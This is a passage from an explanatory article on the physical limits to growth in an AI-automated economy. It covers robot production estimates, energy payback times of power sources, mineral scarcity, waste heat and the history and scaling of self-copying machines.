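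Recovering even an unrealistically large part saves the planner only a few months. Most existing capital makes things people still need, and most of the surplus is in buildings such as houses, which contain little that a factory can use. Making people wait for new cars and appliances doesn't help much either, because durable goods account for less than 2 percent of consumption in the model.

Davidson and Hadshar could still be right about robots, because an industry that made millions of them a year would need a small part of the country's factory space, and converted car plants could supply it. But doubling the electricity supply takes new power stations.

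### A planner who makes no mistakes

The transition model makes fast growth easier than it would be in a real boom. Its planner knows years in advance how many lathes, transformers and power stations the economy will need. Real firms would have to guess, and some would build too many lathes while others waited for transformers. Binder also assumes a mature automated economy from the first day, although the first robot crews would still be learning how to build.

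The model has only 71 industries, so it also doesn't distinguish between kinds of machines. It counts the capacity to make tractors and air conditioners as capacity to make machine tools, which Binder himself expects to be in short supply. In reality, a tractor factory would need new equipment before it could make precision lathes, which would lengthen the early period in which machinery output is supposed to double.

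However, Binder's model starts from the economy of 2017. By the time AI could automate everything, investors would probably have moved a good deal of capital into robots, chips and power, so the first doubling would come sooner than in the model. Binder doesn't estimate how far this would offset the slow start.

### How fast robot production could grow

Denain and Rivière approach the same period from the factory floor. They estimate how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything in their scenario, and they largely leave out robots building robots. They begin with what manufacturers made in 2025:

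| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The six-month doubling for humanoids is weak evidence about future growth. A factory can easily go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand, and most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because inspection and security firms use those robots in their work.

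To estimate how much a surge in demand might speed up production, they look at wars and compare how many times larger output became each year before and after the shock. American fighter plane production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so the annual growth factor became 2.2 times as large.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
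|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

One estimate is that a surge in demand usually speeds up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, leaving out the much larger jump in synthetic rubber. With that acceleration, output of four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months, and output of established types such as arms and drones every 10 to 16 months. By the same method, humanoid production would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030 if the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027.

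Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks. No robot company has that power, but a robot that could do most manual work might attract more money than any weapon. Each case in the table is a single product that took plant, steel and workers from the rest of the economy. Tank production could double in six months because the whole economy didn't have to double with it. Even with this help, no product came close to doubling in four weeks, and American synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry.

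### Gearboxes and factory floors

Denain and Rivière then check whether manufacturers could get the factories and parts. They estimate floor space from the robot maker Agility's RoboFab factory, which has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume RoboFab reaches 60 percent of that target, which would roughly match the number of cars a car plant makes per square foot. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take some 110 million square feet, or about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take around 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends heavily on an untested target.

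Reducers are the scarcest of the parts. A reducer is a gearbox that turns a motor's fast but weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs, use planetary reducers. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. It also makes two million cycloidal reducers a year, which are common in elbows. At four per robot, these are also enough for 500,000 humanoids. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but making that many would use every reducer of both types, including those that other industries now buy.

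Torque sensors and servo motors would run short later than reducers. Factories currently make enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. More dexterous hands would make the shortage of reducers worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints, in each hand. If other makers built similar hands, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers, although many warehouse jobs need only a simple gripper.

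Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surges. That would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Since manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, they would have only about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière regard 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by then as clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million as plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These figures are lower than their estimates based on wartime production, but deserve more weight because they take particular parts into account.

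### Comparing the two estimates

If humanoid production rose from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million a year three years later, it would double every six to eight months. If that pace held for one more year, the world would have made roughly 13 to 28 million humanoids in the four years after the surge. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation arrives and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight.

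This agreement makes Binder's early robot numbers more believable. It supports his later numbers less, because Denain and Rivière stop at 2030 and assume that people still do the work. Robots that helped build factories and gearboxes could raise Denain and Rivière's figures, though probably only after the first few waves of production, once there were enough robots to make a difference.

The two estimates also depend on different assumptions. Denain and Rivière's requires reducer makers to expand at least tenfold in three years and factories to open on schedule. They can assume there will be enough steel and electricity, since even 10 million robots a year would be a small industry compared with the whole economy. Binder's hundreds of millions of robots need an economy several times as large to work in, so his forecast depends on mines, metalworks and power stations growing together. It also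 assumes that no single part delays the rest, and his industry categories are too broad to show a shortage of gearboxes.

With construction delays included, little new capacity opens in the first six months under either estimate. During those months, existing plants and their supplies of materials and power would limit how much output could grow.

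## Energy, raw materials and waste heat

Power stations already run through the night, so an economy that needs much more electricity has to build new ones, and building them takes energy. A power source's energy payback time is the time it needs to deliver the energy that went into making it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. If an economy put all its power into building more power sources, and everything else were free, it would grow at

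g = 1 / energy payback time

An economy's growth rate is limited by how long its power sources take to generate the energy used to build them. Doubling every four weeks requires a growth rate of 9 per year, so power sources would have to generate that energy within a ninth of a year, or about 40 days.

A real economy would need a shorter payback time than that. If builders had to commit the energy two weeks before a panel started work, the payback time would have to be under 29 days. If three-quarters of the power went to other uses, such as making robots and running data centres, it would have to be 10 days even without that delay.

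### What today's power sources allow

Large silicon solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. An economy that spent all its power on making new panels of this kind would double in a little over eight months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that energy payback times are around a year across present methods of producing energy, based on published studies that add up the energy used to make each component of a power source.

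Published energy payback times for solar panels can differ by a factor of about three, depending on how studies count electricity. Suppose that making a panel takes 3,000 megajoules of fuel and that the panel generates 2,000 megajoules of electricity a year. If a study counts the electricity directly, the payback time is 18 months. Many studies instead count the fuel a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity. If that is three times as much energy, the payback time is six months. The longer figure is the better guide for an economy that runs on electricity alone.

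Binder also calculates payback times from the 2017 input-output tables, assuming that robots do all the work and plants run day and night. Oil and gas extraction takes about 40 days to produce the oil and gas needed to replace its own capital, which is about the longest payback time that allows a four-week doubling. Electricity generation takes 30 days to produce the electricity needed to replace its capital. This looks much shorter than a year because most of the energy used to build a present-day power station came from burning fuel, which the calculation counts under other industries.

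If electricity from solar panels replaced fuel everywhere, the payback time for generation would rise to nearly 19 months. That alone would limit output to doubling every 13 months at best. The maximum growth rate for the whole economy would fall from 1.15 to 0.48 per year, so the doubling time would rise from 7 months to 17. At that rate, about three-quarters of all electricity would go into expanding the electricity supply, including making the steel and glass it requires.

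Even if energy were free, Binder's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, with output doubling every five and a half months. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

### How long oil and gas would last

Fossil fuels allow faster growth than solar power in these calculations, but an economy that kept doubling would soon run short of oil. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the recoverable remainder at about 1,500 billion. Roughly a third of the oil burned to date, or 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. An economy four times as large would need another 1,500 billion barrels to build its new capital, which would use up the entire remainder. Cars, aircraft and chemical plants would also use oil in the meantime, and Binder estimates that a single doubling would take 700 to 1,000 billion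 barrels once they are included. Oil would therefore run out between the first doubling and the second, after getting steadily more expensive to extract.

Natural gas would last longer, since people have used only about 16 percent of what is recoverable. Binder expects it to run short after about three doublings, when the economy is eight to ten times its present size. Coal could support many more doublings, but he thinks burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. A reader of his series pointed out that chemical plants can turn coal or gas into oil, as some already do commercially. Binder agreed that oil has plenty of substitutes and said his limit applied only to today's production methods.

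He estimates the cost of switching away from fossil fuels by replacing the whole American power supply with one technology at a time. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, so he assumes one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. Electricity demand then rises by only 42 percent. The growth rates below include the cost of robots and computers and assume that plants run day and night, with no construction delays.

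| Source of energy | g per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, at today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Solar without storage, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Nuclear, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.50 | 17 months |
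| Solar with four-hour batteries, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.45 | 18 months |

Solar with batteries is even slower, and at 2023 costs its output takes over 22 months to double. The figure for nuclear power is optimistic because it leaves out construction time, which is about four years for even the quickest reactors.

These results undermine Binder's estimate that, with all his adjustments, output would double in 14 months. He lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.70 to account for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, but replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries would by itself lower it to 0.45. With the same construction delays as before, g would be about 0.40 and output would double in about 21 months. An economy could avoid most of this slowdown for its first doubling or two by burning gas, so the slowdown would matter most after that.

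It is uncertain how much a switch to solar power would slow growth. In the first part of the series, switching to solar at 2023 costs, without storage, lowers the growth rate by less than a quarter, from 0.79 to 0.61. In the fourth part, a switch to solar lowers it by more than half, from 1.15 to 0.48. The two calculations use different assumptions about the rest of the economy, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

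### Nights and winters

The reader who suggested making oil from coal or gas also objected that four hours of batteries are far too little to make solar power reliable. The four hours refer to a battery running at full power, so it lasts longer at lower power. NREL's *Utility-Scale PV-Plus-Battery*, part of the cost data that Binder uses, describes a plant with 134 megawatts of panels and a battery that can supply 60 megawatts for four hours. If the panels average a fifth of their rated output around the clock, the plant produces about 27 megawatts on average, which its battery can supply for nine hours. That would cover much of a summer night but not a winter night or a cloudy week.

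Seasons are a bigger problem for solar power than nights. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Batteries Need to Get Big—Like, Enormous—for Solar Power to Shine*, a Los Angeles house with enough panels to meet its average needs would fall short by up to about 80 percent of demand on some January days and have daily surpluses of up to 65 percent in May. Dowling (2020) finds that storing energy across seasons, or from one year to the next, can make a grid of wind, solar and batteries cheaper. The need for such storage grows when planners consider more years of weather, because a longer record contains worse spells.

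Binder agreed that four hours were too few and that batteries can be expensive. He pointed to the fourth part of his series, in which he designs a solar power system from scratch, with enough storage to last the night.

### Solar power designed for fast growth

Today's solar panels have heavy glass and frames because they have to survive outdoors for about 25 years. In an economy that doubled every few weeks or months, a panel would only need to last long enough to help build its replacements. Binder therefore designs everything to last one year and makes each part as light as its function allows.

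One proposed solar panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that half a micrometre of material is enough. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place, it delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day.

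Most of the energy cost comes from moving and storing the power. Aluminium cables on steel towers carry it to the factories, and iron-air batteries store it for the night. These batteries turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge, and the iron rusts as they discharge. They return only about 55 percent of the energy they take in, while lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 percent. But iron ore is almost free, and lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for each unit of energy stored.

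| Distance from panels to factories | Energy payback without storage | Energy payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12 days | 10 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

Over long distances, storage shortens the payback time because it lets a thinner cable carry a steady current. Without storage, the cables have to be thick enough for the midday peak, and they carry nothing at night. If the whole 1,000-kilometre system lasted only one year, replacing it annually would take about 3 percent of its energy output.

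Chemistry also limits how far better technology could reduce these times. Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy, which chemists can calculate from the strength of the bonds involved. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap. If every material in the 1,000-kilometre system took the minimum energy to make, the payback time would fall from 10 days to about 3.

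### The energy in the factories

An energy payback time of 10 days would by itself allow output to double in a week. But building the factories that make the panels and cables also takes energy. As with the price of robots, faster growth raises each panel's share of that energy, because factories are younger on average (ten days old in an economy growing at 10 percent a day) and have had less time to make panels.

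For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, Binder estimates that

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g

where g is the growth rate per day. Since g can be at most one divided by the payback time, the highest possible growth rate satisfies

154g² + 10.4g = 1

This gives a growth rate of g = 0.054 per day and a doubling time of 13 days. Aluminium smelting accounts for the largest share of the factories' energy, followed by the plants that make transmission towers and the silicon switches in the power converters.

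| What the calculation includes, for 1,000 km with storage | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the system | 7 days |
| The same, with time for processing and installation | 9 days |
| Energy to make the system and its factories | 13 days |
| The same, with time for processing and for building the factories | 16 days |
| Energy to make the system, using factories like today's, without delays | 32 days |

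Moving materials between factories adds further delay. Binder finds that even if every link in the supply chain took twelve extra days, the shortest doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month, depending on the design.

These limits assume that the power supply uses all of its output to copy itself, but an economy that doubled every four weeks would also need power for other industries. By the formula above, copying the power supply at that pace would take about 35 percent of its output, before counting delays, and leave 65 percent for those industries. With factories like today's, the power supply could not double in four weeks even if it used all of its output to copy itself.

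The estimates rest on a design that nobody has built. The AI model Claude helped Binder design the system and estimated the size of the lightest factories that could make it. The design assumes that panels turn 25 percent of sunlight into electricity, the top of the range he expects from whole panels of this kind, and that the perovskite survives a year outdoors. One battery catalyst also has to last a year, but tests have so far shown only that it works for hundreds of hours. Relative to the energy passing through them, most of the factories would contain between a sixth as much energy as their present-day counterparts and roughly the same amount. By the same measure, the transport fleet would contain about a nineteenth as much as today's.

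The storage covers only nights, so winter remains a problem. The economy could build more panels than it needs in summer. If the darkest days provided only a fifth of average demand, as in the Los Angeles example, the system would need five times as many panels, with their wiring and converters. That would roughly double the payback time to about 21 days, not counting the factories. Building near the equator, where the seasons differ less, would avoid much of this extra construction. Energy-intensive plants such as smelters could also produce more in summer, though they would sit partly idle in winter.

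Even large errors in these figures would leave the payback time far below today's figure of about a year. The design is therefore good evidence that energy need not always prevent doubling within a month or two. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with that pace, but thinks it plausible that vehicles, robots and chips would be slower because they need longer supply chains and more complicated machines.

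### Copper and its substitutes

The power system would also need metal. Binder's solar equipment would contain 16 million tonnes of copper if there were enough of it to supply 18 terawatts, about the world's present energy use. That is about eight months' output from the world's mines. Copper for everything else is harder to find, because miners have already dug up most of the richest ore.

In 1900 the average copper ore contained about 2 percent metal. It now contains about 0.5 percent, so mines process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Halving the copper content doubles the rock processed per tonne of copper, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that it also doubles the trucks, crushers and other capital needed. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy that grows to five times its size with the same methods needs about five times as much copper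 in total.

| Size of the economy | Copper in the ore that mines must turn to | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5 percent | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37 percent | 1.4 |
| Five times as large | 0.25 percent | 2.0 |
| Ten times as large | 0.15 percent | 3.3 |

The assumption may be too pessimistic for small declines. Between 2003 and 2013, the copper content of Chilean ore fell by about a quarter and the mines used 46 percent more energy. They also produced about 30 percent more copper, so energy use per tonne of copper rose by only about 12 percent, much less than the one-third increase that the assumption implies.

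For large declines, the assumption is probably too optimistic. Below about 0.2 percent, the usual method of grinding the rock and floating off the copper minerals stops being practical. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and Binder cites estimates that extracting them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The figure of 3.3 for a tenfold economy lies close to this barrier, and he warns that the trend probably stops holding there.

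There might not be enough copper ore, at any price, for an economy ten times the size of today's. The world has mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, so an economy with ten times as much would need another 7,200 million. Estimates of all remaining copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes. Manufacturers would have to use less copper in each product well before the economy doubled for the fourth time.

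Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to make as copper does today, so the two cables take about the same energy to make. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable in most factories but less convenient in a robot arm.

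Even without substitution, the growth rate of Binder's economy would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed twenty times as much capital. The effect is small because mining accounts for about 4 percent of the supply chain for new capital, and most of the metal in that supply chain is steel. By comparison, if oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall to 0.58.

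These results describe costs rather than speed. They assume that a mining company with enough money and machines can open new mines as fast as demand grows, although a large mine takes about three years to build. An economy that doubled every year would need eight times as much mining capacity under way by the time a mine approved today opened. An economy that doubled every four weeks would double 39 times in the same period, so it could grow only until it ran out of metal from existing mines and scrap.

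### Scarcer metals

Some metals are scarcer than copper but easier to do without. Dysprosium helps the strong magnets in compact motors withstand heat. It makes up only a small part of the rare-earth ores that contain it, so mining more of it means also mining far larger amounts of other metals. Binder estimates that the capital needed per tonne would rise sevenfold in an economy ten times as large. Magnets made of ferrite, an iron compound, need no dysprosium but are only about a tenth as powerful by the usual measure. The minimal solar panels would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from today. Iodine can also be extracted from seawater, and Binder expects that panels could be made without caesium.

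The reader who brought up batteries also asked about gold and silver. He calculated that producing today's amounts of them from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. He accepted that people would use less as prices rose, but pointed out that gold is important in electronics.

The calculation shows that ordinary rock is no substitute for ore, but it probably overstates the threat to growth. Most gold goes into jewellery and bars, which an expanding industry does not need, and the electronics industry uses it mainly in very thin layers. Binder's minimal panel contains neither metal. In his input-output model, a twentyfold rise in the capital needed to mine iron, gold, silver and several other ores together lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.64. That would be a noticeable slowdown, but iron accounts for much of it, and the capital needed to mine iron is unlikely to rise nearly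 that much. The model does not track individual metals into individual products, so it cannot rule out a shortage of gold for a particular component.

### Why a thousandfold increase is different

Iron seems almost unlimited by comparison. At the present rate of mining, reserves would last 76 years, and Binder concludes that a tenfold economy would have no trouble finding enough. But reserves disappear much sooner when mining keeps growing. If they would last R years at today's rate, and mining grows at a rate g, they last

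ln(1 + g·R) / g

Iron ore that would last 76 years at a constant mining rate would last less than six years if mining doubled every year, and about 38 weeks if it doubled every four weeks. All known iron ore, more than four times as much, would last just under eight years and about 46 weeks, respectively.

Iron would not run out completely at that point. It makes up about 5 percent of the Earth's crust, and unlike copper it has no sharp barrier between ore and ordinary rock. Aluminium is more common, at about 8 percent. An economy could therefore keep using poorer and poorer material, but each tonne would take more digging, grinding and energy, and energy use would by then already be causing problems.

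### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. A motor warms its surroundings through friction, and a computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Ten doublings would raise energy use to about 20,000 terawatts, or about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight.

If this energy came from nuclear power or fossil fuels, it would add 40 watts of heat to every square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet would warm until it radiated the extra heat into space. The heat that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so radiating 17 percent more heat requires a temperature about 4 percent higher, which for the Earth is a rise of about 10°C. The real rise would be larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting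 ice exposes darker ground.

Waste heat would become a problem well before the tenth doubling of energy use. It would reach 2.5 watts per square metre after six doublings and 5 after seven. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of nearly 4 watts per square metre. An economy that ran on nuclear power could therefore warm the planet by the same amount between the sixth and seventh doublings, without releasing any carbon dioxide. Fossil fuels would reach that point sooner, since they add carbon dioxide as well as heat.

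Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power because most of the sunlight that a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. The added heat depends on how much darker the panel is than the ground beneath it, and is zero if the two are equally dark. If an average of 200 watts of sunlight falls on each square metre of pale desert that reflects 30 percent, the ground absorbs 140 watts. A panel that reflects only 10 percent absorbs 180 watts, 40 more than the bare ground. If the panel turns 40 watts into electricity, it adds as much heat as the power it delivers. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity would release 120 watts of heat to deliver the same power.

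Solar power would instead run out of space. Binder calculates that the panels he assumes would deliver about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth, a little over eight doublings from today's energy use. Covering the oceans as well would raise the total to roughly 20,000 terawatts, just enough for ten doublings.

Output could grow somewhat further than energy use. An economy that ran on electricity would waste less energy than one that burns fuel, and more efficient processes would save a little more. But iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy, so perfect efficiency would only about double their output on the same energy supply.

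At the historical growth rate, these limits are centuries away. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* cites the physicist Thomas Murphy's calculation that American energy use has grown by 2.9 percent a year since 1650. Ten doublings would take about 240 years at that rate, ten years if energy use doubled every year, and 40 weeks if it doubled every four weeks. A solar-powered economy that doubled every four weeks would cover all the land on Earth after about 33 weeks.

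## Machines and organisms that copy themselves

Today's economy makes copies of its machines through thousands of separate industries, and it has never doubled in less than 15 years. Some engineers have tried to design a much smaller system, either a single machine or a set of factories, that can make a complete copy of itself. Their estimates of the copying time include a year for a factory on the Moon and five weeks for a machine shop in a box. Some forecasters expect even faster growth eventually, because populations of fruit flies and duckweed can double in days.

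### Von Neumann's machine

John von Neumann, after whom economists named the maximum growth rate, also worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. Sceptics had argued that this was impossible because the machine would need a description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

By 1948, von Neumann had worked out how a machine could copy itself, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines. His machine has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that carries a coded description of all three. The building unit follows the tape as instructions and makes a second set of units. The copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the duplicate goes into the new machine. Because the machine copies the tape directly,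 the tape doesn't need to include a description of itself.

He proved that this works for patterns on a grid of squares, where each square changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. One machine with its tape fills about 200,000 squares, and no one ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. The proof leaves out energy and repairs, and it doesn't show how long a metal machine would take to copy itself.

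Von Neumann described a physical version only informally. The machine moves through a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether the tape calls for it, and either attaches it or throws it back. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, point out that these parts are supplied ready-made and are already fairly complicated. With complicated enough parts, copying becomes trivial. A robot that only had to push a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could copy itself in seconds, but somebody else would have done nearly all the manufacturing.

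### A factory on the Moon

In a 1980 summer study sponsored by NASA (report edited by Freitas and Gilbreath), one team designed an automated factory that would copy itself on the Moon using only sunlight and lunar soil. It would grow from a 100-tonne "seed", which the designers thought roughly four Apollo missions could deliver.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how the seed would work. Paving robots melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor 120 metres across, and mining robots dig more soil from a pit around the edge. Chemical plants use acid to separate the soil into its elements. Other machines make electronics, and cast and cut parts from metal and basalt. Robots assemble these into new machinery. A roof of solar cells supplies about 1.7 megawatts.

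After a year of setup, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components each year. If every 100-tonne unit spent a year building one copy, the factory would make about 51,000 tonnes a year by the end of the tenth year. Freitas and Zachary calculate that units working together could make about a million tonnes a year by then, because each new machine would add to production as soon as it was finished. At that pace, output would double in just over eight months. After 18 years it would pass 4 billion tonnes a year, which they compare to the industrial output of all humanity.

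All of this assumes a copying time of one year, which Freitas and Zachary chose as a trial value. They then estimated the equipment and power the seed would need to copy itself in that time, and their estimates of power alone range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The study is therefore weak evidence about how fast a self-copying factory could work, though it carefully describes what one would have to contain.

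### Closure and the last 1 percent

A self-copying system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) ask whether a system can produce everything it consists of and needs. A factory that can make every part except its ball bearings can't copy itself without a supplier of bearings.

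Adding a machine that makes bearings may create new gaps, because the factory may not be able to make that machine's parts. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making them requires machines with 500 new kinds, an average of 0.5 new kinds for each original one. At the same ratio, those 500 require another 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. At a ratio of 0.9 the total would be 10,000, and at 1 or more the list would never end. The real list must be finite, since today's economy makes all its own machines, but nobody knows how short a complete list could be.

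A rigorous test of the lunar design would need an inventory of every screw, spring and circuit, and proof that the factory could make enough of each within a year. The study argued only that this was plausible. Freitas and Zachary did calculate closure for materials. For each chemical element, the soil that the factory must process per kilogram of product is

R = share of the element in the product / (share in the soil × share recovered)

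If the factory extracts every element from the same soil, the element that requires the most soil per kilogram of product determines how much it has to dig. A design that uses 18 elements needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. One that uses 84 elements, in the proportions of American industry, needs 2,984 kilograms. Both designs could get more than 90 percent of their materials from 14 kilograms of soil or less, so most of the digging is for small amounts of rare elements.

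Freitas and Zachary therefore suggest that importing the last 5 to 10 percent may be cheaper than making it. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts", and they are typically light and hard to make, like microchips and precision instruments. The name fits because people lack full closure too. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that they need vitamin C from outside.

Even a small imported share can stop exponential growth. Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 99 percent of itself, doubles every four weeks and imports one tonne of chips and bearings for each copy. If suppliers can spare 1,000 tonnes a year, imports start to limit growth after 27 weeks, when there are about 110 factories. After that, the owners can add only 1,000 factories a year, however fast the machinery works. Cutting the imported share to 0.1 percent would allow just over three more doublings, or another 13 weeks.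 If the suppliers' output grew by 20 percent a year, the number of factories would eventually grow at the same rate.

Machines that copy themselves can also depend on human labour. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that a workshop on space industry expected doubling times as short as two months, but with people on Earth controlling many of the machines and people in space repairing them. At that pace the machinery would grow 64-fold in a year, and the number of repairers would have to grow almost as fast unless each could look after more machines.

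### Why small machines copy themselves faster

Suppose an engineer shrinks a lathe and the part it is cutting to 1/5 of their size in every dimension. The cutting tool moves at the same speed but takes a chip 1/5 as wide and 1/5 as deep, so it removes 1/25 as much metal per second. Since the part has only 1/125 of the volume, the job takes 1/5 of the time. A robot arm shrunk the same way also has 1/5 as far to move.

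The time a machine takes to copy itself should be proportional to its length, or to the cube root of its mass. Smaller machines should therefore copy themselves faster, but they need more power for the same total weight. For example, 125 lathes, each one-fifth the length of the original, together weigh as much as the original but cut five times as much metal per hour.

Living things follow a similar rule. Freitas and Merkle plot copying time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some of which exist only as proposals. The trendline is

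t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M in kilograms. A one-kilogram system takes 206 days, and a system has to be 16 times lighter to copy itself in half the time. The power is a quarter rather than a third because, on one theory, animals and plants distribute food and energy through branching networks. Freitas and Merkle say that researchers have yet to establish whether the same rule applies to machines.

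| System | Mass | Copying time reported or proposed | Time on the trendline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying space probe (proposed) | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |
| Lunar factory (proposed) | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
| 3D printers ("solid printers") | 200–500 kg | 1–3 months | 2.1–2.7 years |
| "Auxons", small self-copying machines (proposed) | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 14 months |

Freitas and Merkle describe the lunar factory as close to the trendline, although its copying time is a tenth of what the formula gives. A tenfold gap looks small on a chart that covers bacteria and space probes, but it is nearly the difference between doubling every year and every four weeks. The trend supports the claim that smaller systems generally copy themselves faster, but it can't be used to predict how fast a particular machine would copy itself.

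Copying time also depends on how much of the work somebody else has already done. One of the fastest machines for its size on the chart is a LEGO robot that assembles copies of itself from a few pieces. Like von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts, it doesn't have to make the pieces itself.

### The Autofac

Carl Feynman's *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) applies the same scaling to a machine shop. Feynman, an engineer, describes an "Autofac", a metal shed about a metre on each side that weighs about 50 kilograms. Inside, a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall uses a milling machine, a lathe, a grinder, a hardening oven and smaller tools. AI software in a distant data centre controls the robot and requests human help when it gets stuck. Given a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, the Autofac builds a second shed and fills it with the same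 machines.

To estimate how long this takes, Feynman starts with an ordinary machine shop. He adds up the price of its machines, subtracts the cost of the steel in them and treats the rest as wages. On that basis, one machinist would need about a year to make another shop, and a professional machinist whom he consulted agreed. He then makes three adjustments:

- The Autofac's tools are a fifth of the normal size, so each job takes a fifth of the time.
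- The robot works day and night, which gives it about four times a machinist's weekly hours.
- It is clumsier than a person, so he doubles the time.

copying time = 1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

A full-size shop with the same robot would take 26 weeks to copy itself, so the rest of the gain comes from shrinking the tools. The assumption that clumsiness makes the robot half as fast as a machinist is a guess. If it were a tenth as fast, even the small shop would take 26 weeks.

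The starting figure of one year is also uncertain. Feynman notes that treating the whole price as wages overstates the labour, because the price also covers transport, marketing and profit. But manufacturers keep that price low by making many lathes with specialised equipment, while an Autofac would have to make one of everything with general tools. He acknowledges that he may have overlooked machines that save a lot of labour, although he has included attachments for winding motors and grinding ball bearings.

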